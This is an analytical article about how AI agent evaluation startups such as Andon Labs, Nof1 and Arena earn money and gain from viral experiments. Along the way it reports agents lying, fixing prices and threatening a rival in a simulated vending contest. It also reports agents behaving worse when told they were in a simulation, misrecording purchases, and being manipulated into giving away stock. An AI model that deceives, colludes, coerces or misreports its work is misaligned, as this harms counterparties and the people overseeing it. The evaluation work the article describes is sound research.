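# How agent evaluation startups make money, and what viral experiments are worth to them

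## What are agent evaluation startups, and what do they run?

Agent evaluation startups are small for-profit firms that test how AI agents behave and publish or sell the results. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. Andon Labs, in San Francisco, and Nof1, in New York, both publish the results of their experiments. Andon Labs has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café, and Nof1 has given them trading accounts with real money.

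Both firms also justify their work by pointing to faults in the usual way of testing a model, which is to give it a fixed list of questions and score its answers out of 100. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the firm's account of its first contest, argues that such questions soon end up in the text models learn from, so a high score may reflect memory. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from the spring of 2026, Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund say that many tests contain errors, which makes the gap between 92 and 93 per cent meaningless. Models also cannot score above 100, whereas an agent that runs a business can always earn more. That is a fair argument for using money as the score, but a bank balance also depends on luck, to a degree that varies with the kind of test.

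### Terms

Suppose an office manager gives a model an email account and a payment card and tells it to keep the kitchen stocked with coffee through March. The model with these tools is the agent. It can't open a mailbox or place an order by itself, so it works through a program called the harness. The harness shows the model the latest messages and a list of permitted actions, carries out the action the model picks, adds the outcome to what the model reads next, and repeats. It also drops or summarises parts of the record once it grows too long for the model to take in. One run covers the whole of March, from the first instruction to the last order. The trace is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did during the run. A counterparty is any person or organisation the agent deals with, such as the roaster who sells the beans or a colleague who asks for oat milk.

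A model may happen to do well in one harness and badly in another. Andon Labs' founders admit that they could have unknowingly built a harness that favours a particular model. They use the same simple harness for every model to reduce that risk.

A trace can be too long for a small staff to read. A single run of Andon Labs' vending simulation involves hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When the interviewers asked how the firm gets through the logs of its real vending machines, Backlund said that they skim them, sometimes have a model read them, and are probably missing some things. So the public hears only what someone has selected from a run's trace.

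### Three kinds of test

A simulated business is a software model of a firm, with invented money, customers and suppliers, that an agent runs for a score. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' first public test, the agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It emails suppliers, fills a limited number of slots and pays a $2 daily fee for the location. One early agent decided that the fee was a cybercrime and wrote to the FBI, but got no answer because Andon Labs had not programmed one. The simulation has no law either, and two agents who agree on prices inside it cheat no real customers.

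In exchange, the firm can repeat the experiment. It can start every model from the same position and run each one about ten times, by Petersson's estimate. It can also change a sentence in the agent's instructions and start again to see whether the behaviour changes. The main obstacle is the cost of running the models.

A live arena is a public contest in which several models do the same task at the same time and their ranking is updated as they go. For the first season of Alpha Arena, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange without a central operator. blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025) reports that the firm made the wallet addresses public so that outsiders could follow the accounts. The money is real, so Nof1 bears the loss from a bad trade. Real traders also use the market, but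 the agents never communicate with them.

All six models faced the same market prices in the same weeks, so they competed on equal terms within the season, but nobody can rerun those weeks. Ten reruns of a simulation might show whether the first winner was good or lucky. A second season cannot show this in the same way, because the market conditions will be different.

In a field deployment, an agent works with real money and real people outside a simulation. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is the most complete example. According to Observer, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave $100,000 and a corporate card to an agent called Luna, which recruited two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) also reports. The shop is subject to the same laws as any other, and the agent's mistakes affect people who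 did not design the experiment.

Very little of this is repeatable. Andon Labs has one shop and one café, and Petersson concedes that two sites cannot show with any statistical confidence which models make a profit. The shop's agent, Luna, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April 2026. By July it was running on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Staff also receive automatic alerts when Luna breaks its instructions and can step in, so the shop's results are partly due to them. Replaying a moment from the deployment as a simulation is a partial remedy, and Andon Labs did this with seven models after Luna recommended dismissing a worker.

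The founders give up so much control for two reasons. The first is that real people surprise agents in ways that simulated people do not. Andon Labs expected its first real vending machine to sell snacks, but the office staff asked for strange specialty items. The second is that models are good at noticing when they are in a simulation. Agents in Vending-Bench behaved worse when Andon Labs told them that they were in a simulation and that their actions affected nobody. If that holds generally, simulations don't reliably show how an agent would behave in a real shop, and the founders can only find out by having it run one.

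Some experiments combine features of these types. In Vending-Bench Arena, four models compete as rival vendors, as they would in a live arena, but the money is simulated. Butter-Bench has a language model direct a small, physical wheeled robot through household errands in real rooms, with no business to run.

### The firms

Petersson and Backlund went to the same high school in Sweden. Petersson studied AI at ETH Zürich and worked at Google and Disney Research. Backlund was a data engineer at the AI arm of McKinsey, the consultancy, before he joined Andon Labs in 2024. The firm started in 2023 and went through the winter 2024 batch of Y Combinator, an investor that takes on young companies in groups. Y Combinator's public profile of the firm, *Andon Labs*, lists a team of ten, while another copy of the profile lists eight, along with jobs in San Francisco and Stockholm. Andon Labs began with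 private tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can replicate itself, and Anthropic was an early customer. Its public work started with Vending-Bench, and Petersson now sorts the projects into simulations, real-life deployments and robots. The firm also hopes to create the kind of business it examines. According to its profile, it is building "the Safe Autonomous Organization", and Petersson has said that the vision is to automate every part of an organisation.

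Nof1, founded by Jay Azhang, has a narrower focus and works only on financial markets. VCBacked's *Nof1* (2026) lists it as a seed-stage startup in New York. Blockworks' *AI trades on Hyperliquid* reports that Nof1 calls itself the DeepMind of financial market research. In the first season of Alpha Arena, it wanted to learn whether a large language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance and no training for the job. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article from late November, presents the contest as a way to observe models under real financial constraints rather than to sell trading tools.

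Arena, formerly LMArena, is much larger than Andon Labs and Nof1, but like them it built a company on a ranking that the public can watch. It grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. Most of this work concerns single answers, while Andon Labs and Nof1 study agents that run for weeks. Alpha Arena and Vending-Bench Arena are separate from Arena, despite the similar names.

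### The experiments by date

- February 2025: Vending-Bench (Andon Labs), the simulated vending machine. This is the founders' date; a French history of the firm's tests, *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, puts the launch in late 2024.
- Early 2025: Project Vend (Andon Labs with Anthropic), a real vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with later ones in New York and London.
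- 17 October 2025: Alpha Arena, Season 1 (Nof1), six models trading cryptocurrency. It closed on 3 November, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.
- 19 November 2025: Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 (Nof1), several contests in US shares. The start date comes from a betting market on the outcome, hosted by Struct.
- By early 2026: Vending-Bench 2 (Andon Labs), the same idea with a better harness, and Vending-Bench Arena, its competitive version.
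- By spring 2026: Butter-Bench (Andon Labs), the household robot.
- April 2026: Andon Market (Andon Labs), the San Francisco shop.
- Early May 2026: Andon Café (Andon Labs), a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. The programmer Simon Willison was already passing on its mishaps on 5 May, in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).
- 14 September 2026: Pion (Andon Labs), a platform that lets outsiders hand a company of their own to the firm's agents.

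Pion is more a product than an experiment, though Andon Labs already used it to run the vending machines, the shop, the café and some radio stations. These businesses were still losing money at the launch, according to a Russian news report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, from May 2026, is probably about Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena, not a third season. It describes eight models in four contests, with $10,000 for each model in each contest. The total of $320,000 matches the sum that Azhang announced for Season 1.5 in a post that ForkLog reproduced. The headline of the November article on Sina also puts the number of seasons at two.

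Andon Labs also has smaller projects. It tries out new ideas on Bengt, an office agent with email, a phone number and a camera. In Blueprint-Bench, another of its projects, models try to draw an apartment's floor plan from 20 photographs and do no better than chance. The firm also supplied the hardware and software integration for a vending machine. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the machine into giving away its whole stock, which Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions.

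The firms chose these experiments themselves. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs' rule of thumb for choosing its next project is what would be fun, and that a real vending machine sounded fun "and maybe also scientifically useful". Backlund told Observer that Andon Labs wants to show how capable the agents are, which an account of the failures alone would hide.

Neither remark is damning, since university researchers also follow their curiosity and many have a point to make. But Backlund advises newcomers to publish a test, try to get some traction for it and then approach the laboratories. For a small firm that follows this advice, attention is part of how it finds customers. The people who need that attention also choose the experiment, hold the traces and write the post. The central question is how much the need for attention affects what these firms test, whom their agents deal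 with and which results they report.

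## Who pays these firms, and for what?

Andon Labs' main customers are AI laboratories, according to its profile on AI Engineer, a conference website. Arena also sells to laboratories and has disclosed the scale of those sales. Nof1 appears to rely mainly on money from investors. All three are private companies that don't have to publish accounts, so much of what the public knows about their income comes from their founders.

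### Private tests for laboratories

Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs published none of the dangerous-capability tests it ran for early customers such as Anthropic. The founders have since given a rough idea of the subjects in the firm's announcement of Pion, which *Andon Labs lance Pion* reproduces in French. They say the firm tested whether models could remove their own safeguards and whether they could run large phishing campaigns, which use fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

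The founders started without a contract. By Petersson's account, they built tools they were convinced a laboratory would need, set up a server and let Anthropic use it for free. After a while, Anthropic's researchers decided the tools were useful and that they should probably pay for them. Petersson told the interviewers he wasn't sure this was the best route for anyone else.

Personal introductions also helped the firm find customers. Petersson writes in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that the firm's first idea failed, and that three weeks after dropping it the founders were working on something that earned money. People in the AI safety community had introduced them to the customer, probably Anthropic, though the essay doesn't name it. This community has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Petersson found its members unusually willing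 to help, including people who would count as competitors in another industry. The firm found its second big customer through the Y Combinator network.

Andon Labs now also has a website for its agent evaluations. Visitors can compare models, try a test as a human player, connect their own agents through a programming interface or ask for a custom evaluation.

This market's weakness is that it has few buyers. Andon Labs sells mainly to researchers, and Petersson writes that AI safety startups often depend on researchers and government employees. University researchers are numerous but have little money. Petersson's answer is to "charge more", which is standard Y Combinator advice. He reasons that customers know a young firm has guessed its first price, so they will try to bargain before they walk away. In AI safety, they also have hardly any other suppliers to turn to.

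The same shortage makes Andon Labs dependent on its customers. A host of Latent Space named Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as the laboratories the firm works with, and the founders did not correct him. A firm with four big customers may be able to charge them more, but it would struggle to replace one that left. Neither the essay nor the interview gives a price, a total or the share of revenue that comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's share would be the most useful figure, because a firm that gets a tenth of its income from one laboratory can criticise it far more freely than a firm that gets two-thirds.

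The laboratories' names also help Andon Labs recruit. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Andon Labs* promises applicants a "front row seat to the frontiers of AI" through the firm's collaborations. Luma's *Andon Labs x BASIS*, the page for a recruiting event, advertises that Anthropic and Google use Vending-Bench at every major model release. This use doesn't show that either company pays for it, since a laboratory can quote a good score as publicity.

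### What a client can keep private

A system card is a report on a model's tests and risks that the developer publishes with the model. According to Latent Space, Andon Labs was the only outside tester with its own section in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the interview, the section covers Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run rival vending businesses. In the simulation, the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, dictated its prices and threatened to cut off its supplies.

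Such a section lets Anthropic show readers that somebody outside the company examined the model, and it gives Andon Labs a public reference from a client. Andon Labs also gets to run the model before release, which is important for a firm that ranks new models. The founders did not say in the interview whether Anthropic paid for this test.

Access came with restrictions, and the founders could repeat only what the card says about Mythos Preview. A host remarked that they were obviously "NDA'd" (under a non-disclosure agreement), and the founders neither disputed this nor described the terms. Petersson joked that their posts about the model were their lowest-effort ever because they could share only screenshots of the card.

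The restriction covered a question that matters a great deal for the result. A host had noticed that the agent's instructions seemed to mention that the losers would be shut down, and he asked whether different wording would change the behaviour. Petersson said he couldn't comment on Mythos Preview, but that Andon Labs has run this comparison on other models. Their bad behaviour disappears, he said, if the instructions tell the agent that only its ethics count towards its score. The behaviour changes gradually as the wording moves from that to an order to pursue profit at any cost. Andon Labs may well know how much of Mythos Preview's threatening came from the model and how much from the instructions, but a reader of the card cannot tell.

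The evidence on Andon Labs suggests that laboratories do not pay it for flattering results. In the same interview, Petersson said that every Anthropic model since Claude Opus 4.6 had lied and fixed prices in the simulation, while the recent models from OpenAI and Google almost never did. He called this the wrong direction. A firm that wanted to protect its earliest client would be unlikely to say so on a podcast, and Anthropic itself published the finding about Mythos Preview.

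Andon Labs says its findings were also useful to the client in practice. In the Pion announcement, it claims that Anthropic changed how it trained Claude Opus 4.8 and that this greatly reduced deception. The claim makes Andon Labs look good, and Anthropic would have to confirm it. It is at least plausible, because a lab has good reason to want bad news about a model while it can still act on it.

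The conflict is over who else learns the results, and when. Under a confidentiality agreement, the laboratory can decide which findings are published, in how much detail and with what explanation. This can distort comparisons between companies, because a laboratory that lets Andon Labs publish an alarming result looks worse than one that does not. Vending-Bench partly corrects for this, since Andon Labs can run it on any company's model after release, but the private tests of dangerous capabilities have no public equivalent.

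### Arena and the size of the market

The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena introduced a paid model-testing service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. The company's annualised revenue was $30 million by December and $100 million by the end of June 2026. Annualised revenue projects the current pace of sales over twelve months, so $100 million means roughly $8.3 million a month.

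Arena's revenue could stop quickly. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told the news site TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use. They don't have subscriptions, so a laboratory that orders fewer tests next month will pay less. Investors have accepted that risk and put $250 million into the company, including $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of nearly $2 billion. They include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed.

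Arena sells laboratories and other large companies detailed analysis of how people respond to their models. The data comes from visitors to its website, who have compared pairs of answers more than 10 million times. Angelopoulos says that he competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human judgements for training models. This suggests that much of Arena's income comes from budgets for improving models, which are far larger than any budget for safety testing. The Next Web reports that Mercor alone passed $1 billion in annualised revenue earlier in 2026.

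Arena therefore ranks the companies that pay it, and those companies quote its rankings when they launch a model. Even if the ranking is entirely honest, a laboratory that buys the analysis learns more about what voters like than a competitor that doesn't, and can train its next model to please them. Outside researchers have already disputed the fairness of the rankings. Arena has some protection against pressure from a single client, because its ranking would lose its value to the other clients if they stopped trusting it.

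But a public ranking doesn't guarantee income. Yupp, which also asked the public to choose between models, had raised $33 million and still closed in March 2026. The Next Web describes it as Arena's last direct competitor.

### Vending machines, a shop and a café

Andon Labs has also put vending machines in its clients' offices. Petersson told Latent Space that most of the AI labs now have one. The first went to Anthropic. He and Backlund wanted to try their simulated business in the real world and needed somewhere safe from vandals, so they pitched the idea to the people they already worked with at Anthropic, who gave them the space.

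The machines bring in little from sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine, before the cost of the goods. If Andon Labs makes a living from the machines, the laboratories must be paying for them in some other way, but the founders have not said in these accounts whether they do. Petersson said an early selling point was that a machine encouraged a laboratory's researchers to chat with their own model and see how it handled situations unlike its training. A machine in the office also keeps Andon Labs visible to the people who might commission its next test.

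The shop in San Francisco costs about twice as much to run as it earns. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the agent's estimate of $14,300 a month in operating costs, against $6,000 to $8,000 in revenue. By September, about five months after the opening, the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. The rent alone will total $270,000 over the three-year lease.

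The café in Stockholm took in 10,000 kronor, or about $1,068, in its first week, according to Observer. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts its revenue over fourteen days at more than $4,000. The agent, Mona, sold 300 coffees for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they account for almost a third of it. Few ordinary cafés could sell the name of a pastry, and the startup was presumably paying for the publicity.

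These businesses make sense as research or advertising, and Backlund told Observer that retail profit is not the aim. The job page on Y Combinator's site offers $5,000 to $6,000 a month, so one employee on that salary costs nearly as much as the shop takes in, before it pays for stock. Clients or investors must cover the losses, and both have a reason to care what the shop appears to prove.

### Pion

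With Pion, Andon Labs has begun to look for customers outside the laboratories. The platform gives an owner's agents email, a phone, a browser, banking and a secure computer terminal. A supervising agent called Andonos keeps the other agents working toward the owner's goals and reports back, so the owner only has to deal with Andonos. Andon Labs improved the system in-house for more than a year before opening a waitlist in September 2026.

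For now Pion is probably an expense. Andon Labs calls it a research preview, and *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* reports that the firm offers some teams grants to test it. According to the announcement, the launch also has a scientific purpose, because outsiders can try autonomous businesses in many more fields than Andon Labs could enter by itself. Each customer therefore adds to the firm's supply of experiments without Andon Labs having to lease the premises.

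Before the launch, Petersson had been making the case for such a product to potential buyers. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he spoke in June at a Fortune conference for chief operating officers. He advised large companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves, run by AI, to find out how close they were to complete replacement. He estimated that this was zero years away for a vending machine business, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. He also warned that the danger to established companies would come from rivals with no humans.

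Andon Labs had prepared a demonstration for the same event. About 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to buy things for the people attending. Vendo refused to supply firearms and detected a forged letter from the hotel, but it also lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had never made and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Lichtenberg doesn't mention whether Fortune paid for the demonstration. His article includes the failures, so the audience for the sales argument could also read about the product's weaknesses.

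Petersson's emphasis varies with his audience. He told the executives that he didn't think humans could do much better at running the vending machine at Anthropic. A few weeks earlier, he had told the engineers who listen to Latent Space that models were still far worse than a decent human at the simulated version. Both statements could be true, since they concern different tests, but the executives heard the one that would make them want an agent.

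A business that gives Pion control of its bank account needs reliable agents. Stories about an agent that orders 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove entertain the public and may interest a laboratory, but they would worry this customer. The shop and the café run on Pion, so posts about them now also reflect on the product. This gives Andon Labs a new reason to report that its agents are improving. Paying customers may also not want the firm to publish what went wrong in their businesses.

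Andon Labs admits that its own businesses on Pion lose money, but the X post that launched the platform said, "Setup is trivial, the agents do the rest," and invited readers to find out how much Pion could make by running other companies.

Pion could also complicate Andon Labs' relations with the AI laboratories. The San Francisco shop has run on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic is Andon Labs' customer, its supplier and the maker of the models it tests. According to SFGate, the shop's revenue is far below the cost of the tokens its agent uses. If Pion attracts many customers, the price and quality of Anthropic's models will matter more to Andon Labs.

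### Investors

Andon Labs has sold shares to investors, including Y Combinator, but none of the founders' accounts used here give the amounts. Petersson's essay mentions only that early revenue "ultimately made fundraising easy". According to AI Engineer, Petersson founded the company as Vectorview with Emil Fröberg, who later stepped down as chief executive but kept shares.

The essay, which still treats GPT-4 as a current model, says more about what investors might do to a firm like his. He writes that the good a person does is the product of two quantities:

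Impact = Magnitude × Direction

Magnitude is how much influence the work has, and direction is how far that influence is for the better. Petersson thinks most people chase magnitude, but some idealists make the opposite mistake and choose work that is certainly good but has little influence. He admits that growth can worsen direction, because a firm that expands quickly will hire people who don't share its mission and may have to give votes to investors who put profit first. He still recommends growth because he considers refusing to take that risk "the easy way out".

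In this invented example, direction runs from −1 (wholly harmful) to 1 (wholly good). A small firm with a magnitude of 10 and a direction of 0.8 has an impact of 8. If its magnitude grows tenfold and its direction drops to 0.2, its impact rises to 20. In general, a firm that grows tenfold does more good than before as long as it keeps more than a tenth of its original direction. But if its direction falls below zero, growth multiplies the harm. If the larger firm will end up at either 0.2 or −0.2, growth has the higher expected impact only when the chance of −0.2 is below 30 per cent.

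Petersson calls his view an "uninformed intuition" and asks readers for counterexamples. His argument depends on someone noticing when the direction changes. That takes judgement and is harder than counting revenue or page views, and the founders who have to judge it also own shares. In a firm that tests AI models, outsiders would have trouble seeing a change for the worse, because it might consist of a few awkward tests that nobody runs, or a few results that go to the client but aren't published.

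SUI Group and Karatage led a $15 million seed round for Nof1 in May 2026. BitcoinWorld's *AI Trading Lab Nof1 Secures $15M From Sui Group and Carthage*, which misnames Karatage, relies on a report by CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site. The $15 million is about forty times the $380,000 that the models received to trade with in the first two rounds of Alpha Arena, so Nof1 can afford many more contests.

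SUI Group, a Nasdaq-listed company, tries to attract large investors to the SUI blockchain, a shared digital ledger with its own currency. BitcoinWorld suggests that the investment could bring more users to that blockchain. The first season of Alpha Arena sent its audience to Hyperliquid. SUI Group would presumably prefer a contest that brought traders to SUI, but the article reports no plan for one. If Nof1 did move to SUI, readers would want to know whether it moved because SUI was a better place to test models or because an owner had an interest in SUI.

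Karatage is a London hedge fund. According to BitcoinWorld, a fund like this can use Nof1 to explore automated trading without building the technology itself. Karatage has little use for a public contest where anyone can follow the accounts, because a profitable strategy usually earns less once other traders copy it. The fund would do better if Nof1 kept its best discoveries private and published the rest. BitcoinWorld quotes neither investor, so these motives are inferences from each investor's business.

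BitcoinWorld says that the money will speed up the development of Alpha Arena, but it mentions no paying customers and no product for ordinary traders. If Nof1 starts selling trading tools to the public, it will need people to believe that AI models can make money in the markets. Alpha Arena's first season worked as an experiment, but most of the models lost money, which would make such tools harder to sell.

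## What does a viral experiment bring a small firm?

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench in February 2025, and almost nobody noticed it for about two months. Petersson told the Latent Space podcast that the founders had "tweeted a bunch" about it, to little effect. Around Easter, a post about it by someone they didn't know went viral. A year later, one of the podcast's hosts recalled that the firm had "burst onto the scene" with the test.

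By then Andon Labs already had its most important client, Anthropic, which was a customer for private tests before the firm had published anything. The viral post therefore can't have led to that contract. It probably didn't bring in the second big customer either, since Petersson credits the Y Combinator network for that one in an essay that seems to be older than Vending-Bench.

It is harder to tell whether the viral post led to the real vending machine at Anthropic. A host who saw the machine in June 2025 recalled that it had been there for about two months, so it probably arrived around the time of the post. But the founders pitched it to people they already worked with, so they may not have needed the publicity.

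Andon Labs tells applicants on its Y Combinator job page that the Vending-Bench paper "got almost a million views". Hardly any research paper has a million readers, so the figure presumably counts every time a post about the paper appeared on someone's screen, including when people scrolled past the story of the agent and the FBI.

It is also hard to say which experiment made Andon Labs famous. In the interview, one host confused Vending-Bench, the simulation, with the real vending machine in Anthropic's office, and the other said everyone does this. Anthropic wrote about the real machine on its own blog, so some of the attention Andon Labs gets came from its client's audience.

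### Clients, staff and press

Backlund advises publishing a test first, but he claims only a modest benefit from the publicity. If no laboratory takes an interest, he says, the test's makers will "at least have something to reach out with". This is believable for Andon Labs, which could show prospective clients Vending-Bench when its earlier work for Anthropic was confidential.

By spring 2026 the firm was also working with OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI, according to the host's list, and most of the laboratories had one of its vending machines. Fame may have helped, but the dates fit equally well with Anthropic's researchers recommending the firm to people they knew elsewhere. The founders didn't explain how each laboratory first got in touch, which would settle the question.

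There is a better case that viral experiments help a firm hire. When a host asked how listeners could help the firm or give it money, Petersson answered that it was hiring, and added that the team always has too much to do. A firm that busy can't do much with extra contracts until it has more people.

The salary on the job page comes to $60,000 to $72,000 a year, which is low for a senior post in San Francisco, so the firm probably needs to offer applicants something else as well. It includes the million views and the "huge hit" of the machine in Anthropic's office in its pitch to them.

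Press coverage of one experiment has also led to coverage of the next, by making it easier to explain to people who don't know the firm. When Andon Labs opened its San Francisco shop in April 2026, reporters introduced it through the firm's earlier vending machine, a commercial failure whose AI had been persuaded by Wall Street Journal reporters to give away its stock. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* began with the machine, and Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business daily, used it to explain who Andon Labs was.

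The coverage also helped put Petersson in front of possible buyers. Lichtenberg opens his report on the Fortune conference with the vending machine at Anthropic and calls the work one of the more striking demonstrations of autonomous AI. The audience included chief operating officers, and the one from Slack, the workplace messaging company, asked Petersson how his agents handle complicated workplaces. Three months later, Andon Labs opened the waiting list for Pion.

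Even a scornful article can advertise a product. On 14 September Slashdot relayed an SFGate reporter's account of visiting the shop under the headline "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". The same item mentioned that Andon Labs was opening its platform to outsiders. Slashdot's readers are mostly technical people, and some might want to try it. The number who joined the waiting list after reading about the shop would be a far better measure of the coverage's worth than the number of views.

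### The price of Andon Market

Vending-Bench required some programming and money to run the models. The shop is a much larger commitment. Three years of rent total $270,000, and Luna's starting fund brings that to $370,000, excluding any wages and model costs that Andon Labs pays separately. The same money would pay one person at the advertised salary for more than five years.

This sum may count some of the money twice. If the monthly costs that Luna estimated for Observer include rent, the shop loses between $6,300 and $8,300 a month, or about $227,000 to $299,000 over the lease. Luna's fund fell by $40,000 in the first five months, or $8,000 a month, which is within that range and suggests that the rent comes out of the fund. A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report gives Luna's own break-even point as about $500 a day in sales, or roughly $15,000 a month, which is close to the $14,300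 in costs that Luna estimated.

SFGate reports that the model's tokens cost far more than the shop earns, so the model may cost Andon Labs more than the premises do.

In return, Andon Market made the front page of The New York Times. It displays the page on its website, with links to coverage by USA Today, NBC News and the local television station KRON4. Bloomberg, Business Insider, Fortune and Inc. covered the shop too. In *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Sherwood News asked Luna about union busting and whether an AI deserves to be paid. The shop also appeared in the trade press for payments, in PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, and for visitor attractions, in blooloop's *Andon Market*.

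At least eighteen outlets have covered the shop. By mid-September Andon Labs had paid about $37,500 in rent, and Luna had used $40,000. Even if these costs don't overlap, the firm had spent $77,500, or about $4,300 per outlet, not counting wages and tokens paid for separately. Advertising can't buy a news story on the front page of The New York Times, so the shop has been cheap publicity so far. Andon Labs will still owe the remaining rent if reporters lose interest.

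Journalists have already returned to the story once, giving a shop with two employees a second wave of national coverage without a new lease or a new experiment. The first articles followed the launch post of 9 April. On 14 August, Andon Labs published a post about Luna's decision to fire a worker, and The Next Web ran its own version the next day. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Inc. and the local news site SFist followed.

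The bluntest criticism of the project comes from SFist. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that the shop has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool". He admits that writing about the project helps Andon Labs, a problem for any critic of a publicity stunt, who has to describe the stunt to object to it. He wrote about it anyway because he thinks ordinary businesses may soon have managers like Luna.

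The founders had already answered this charge in their launch post, which blooloop quotes. They wrote that the project was "not for economic opportunity" and that they had no plans for a chain of AI-run shops. They said they expected such businesses to come anyway and would rather run the first one themselves, while monitoring every interaction. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, replied that people who don't want a certain future don't usually try to be the first to build it.

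The commenter's point is weaker than it sounds, because safety researchers often study what worries them by building a small version of it. But the founders' statement is too broad. It is believable about retail, since the shop loses money every month and the firm hasn't opened a second one. It is less believable about Pion, which Andon Labs had been developing since before the shop opened and was inviting other companies to use within about five months of the launch post. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also reports that the firm gave Luna the goal of turning a profit, which Petersson told the station was "really feasible" as models improve.

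A real employee ignoring his manager's instructions is useful evidence about AI managers, whoever benefits from the story, so Barmann is wrong if he means that nobody can learn anything from the shop. The shop can be both research and advertising, and Andon Labs would have good commercial reasons to keep it open even if it stopped producing useful research.

The attention has done less for the shop's own sales. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's thirteenth day, Luna wrote that some customers came because they were curious about the AI, but that novelty brings people in once and they would need other reasons to return. SFGate's reporter visited five months later and found no customers. A single visit proves little, but an empty shop is what one would expect if the curious people had already visited.

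### What people pass on

The best-known research on this question, Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), examined which of about 7,000 New York Times articles reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Articles that aroused awe, anger or anxiety made the list more often than others. An article one standard deviation above the average for anger, which would put it in roughly the top sixth, was about a third more likely to make the list, and awe had nearly as strong an effect. The same increase in sadness made an article about a sixth less likely to appear. Surprising, interesting and useful articles also did better.

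Berger and Milkman controlled for how prominently the newspaper displayed each article, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. They also ran experiments, and in one, people were more willing to share the funnier of two versions of a story. But their articles date from 2008, when readers emailed stories to people they knew. On X, software determines how many strangers see a post, and it may favor other qualities.

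Andon Labs' best-known stories still fit the pattern. An agent that reports a $2 fee to the FBI is funny and surprising, and one that dismisses a worker makes some readers anxious or angry. Willison shared the firm's post about its Stockholm café and wrote that these experiments "often throw out amusing anecdotes". He quoted the anecdote about the 120 eggs and another about the agent ordering 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the agent's stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

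The café's agent also hired two baristas and dealt with suppliers and permits. These tasks matter more to anyone who wants to know whether agents can run businesses, but few people would share a story about them. Backlund wants the public to see how capable the agents are, but coverage leans towards the agents' failures because people prefer to share those.

None of this lets a firm predict which experiment will go viral. Vending-Bench's contents didn't change between February and Easter, when a stranger's post made it famous. But a firm can improve its chances by running more experiments, or by running one that keeps producing incidents, such as a shop whose staff, deliveries and customers produce them every week.

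### Whether attention turns into money

Nof1's first trading contest ended in November 2025, and the firm announced its $15 million seed round about six months later. The contest may have attracted the investors, or they may have been interested in automated trading all along, at a time when many AI startups were raising money. The timing fits either explanation, and choosing between them would require knowing when the investors first spoke to Nof1, or how similar firms without a famous contest fared.

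Yupp failed despite having money and publicity. Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne, a former Google employee, opened the site to the public in June 2025. Visitors could ask several of its more than 500 AI models a question for free and choose the answer they preferred. Yupp raised more than $33 million in a seed round led by Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Jimmy Lin, AI researcher and Yupp chief scientist* (2025). YesPress reports in an unsigned profile that 1.3 million users registered.

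Gupta announced Yupp's closure in March 2026, less than a year after the launch. TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations* reports that he blamed a lack of product-market fit, meaning that demand for the product wasn't strong enough. In his statement, which Infinity Compliance reproduces, he wrote that it was "best to acknowledge what's not working early" and that the company would return its remaining money to investors. Gupta evidently didn't think a bigger audience would fix the problem.

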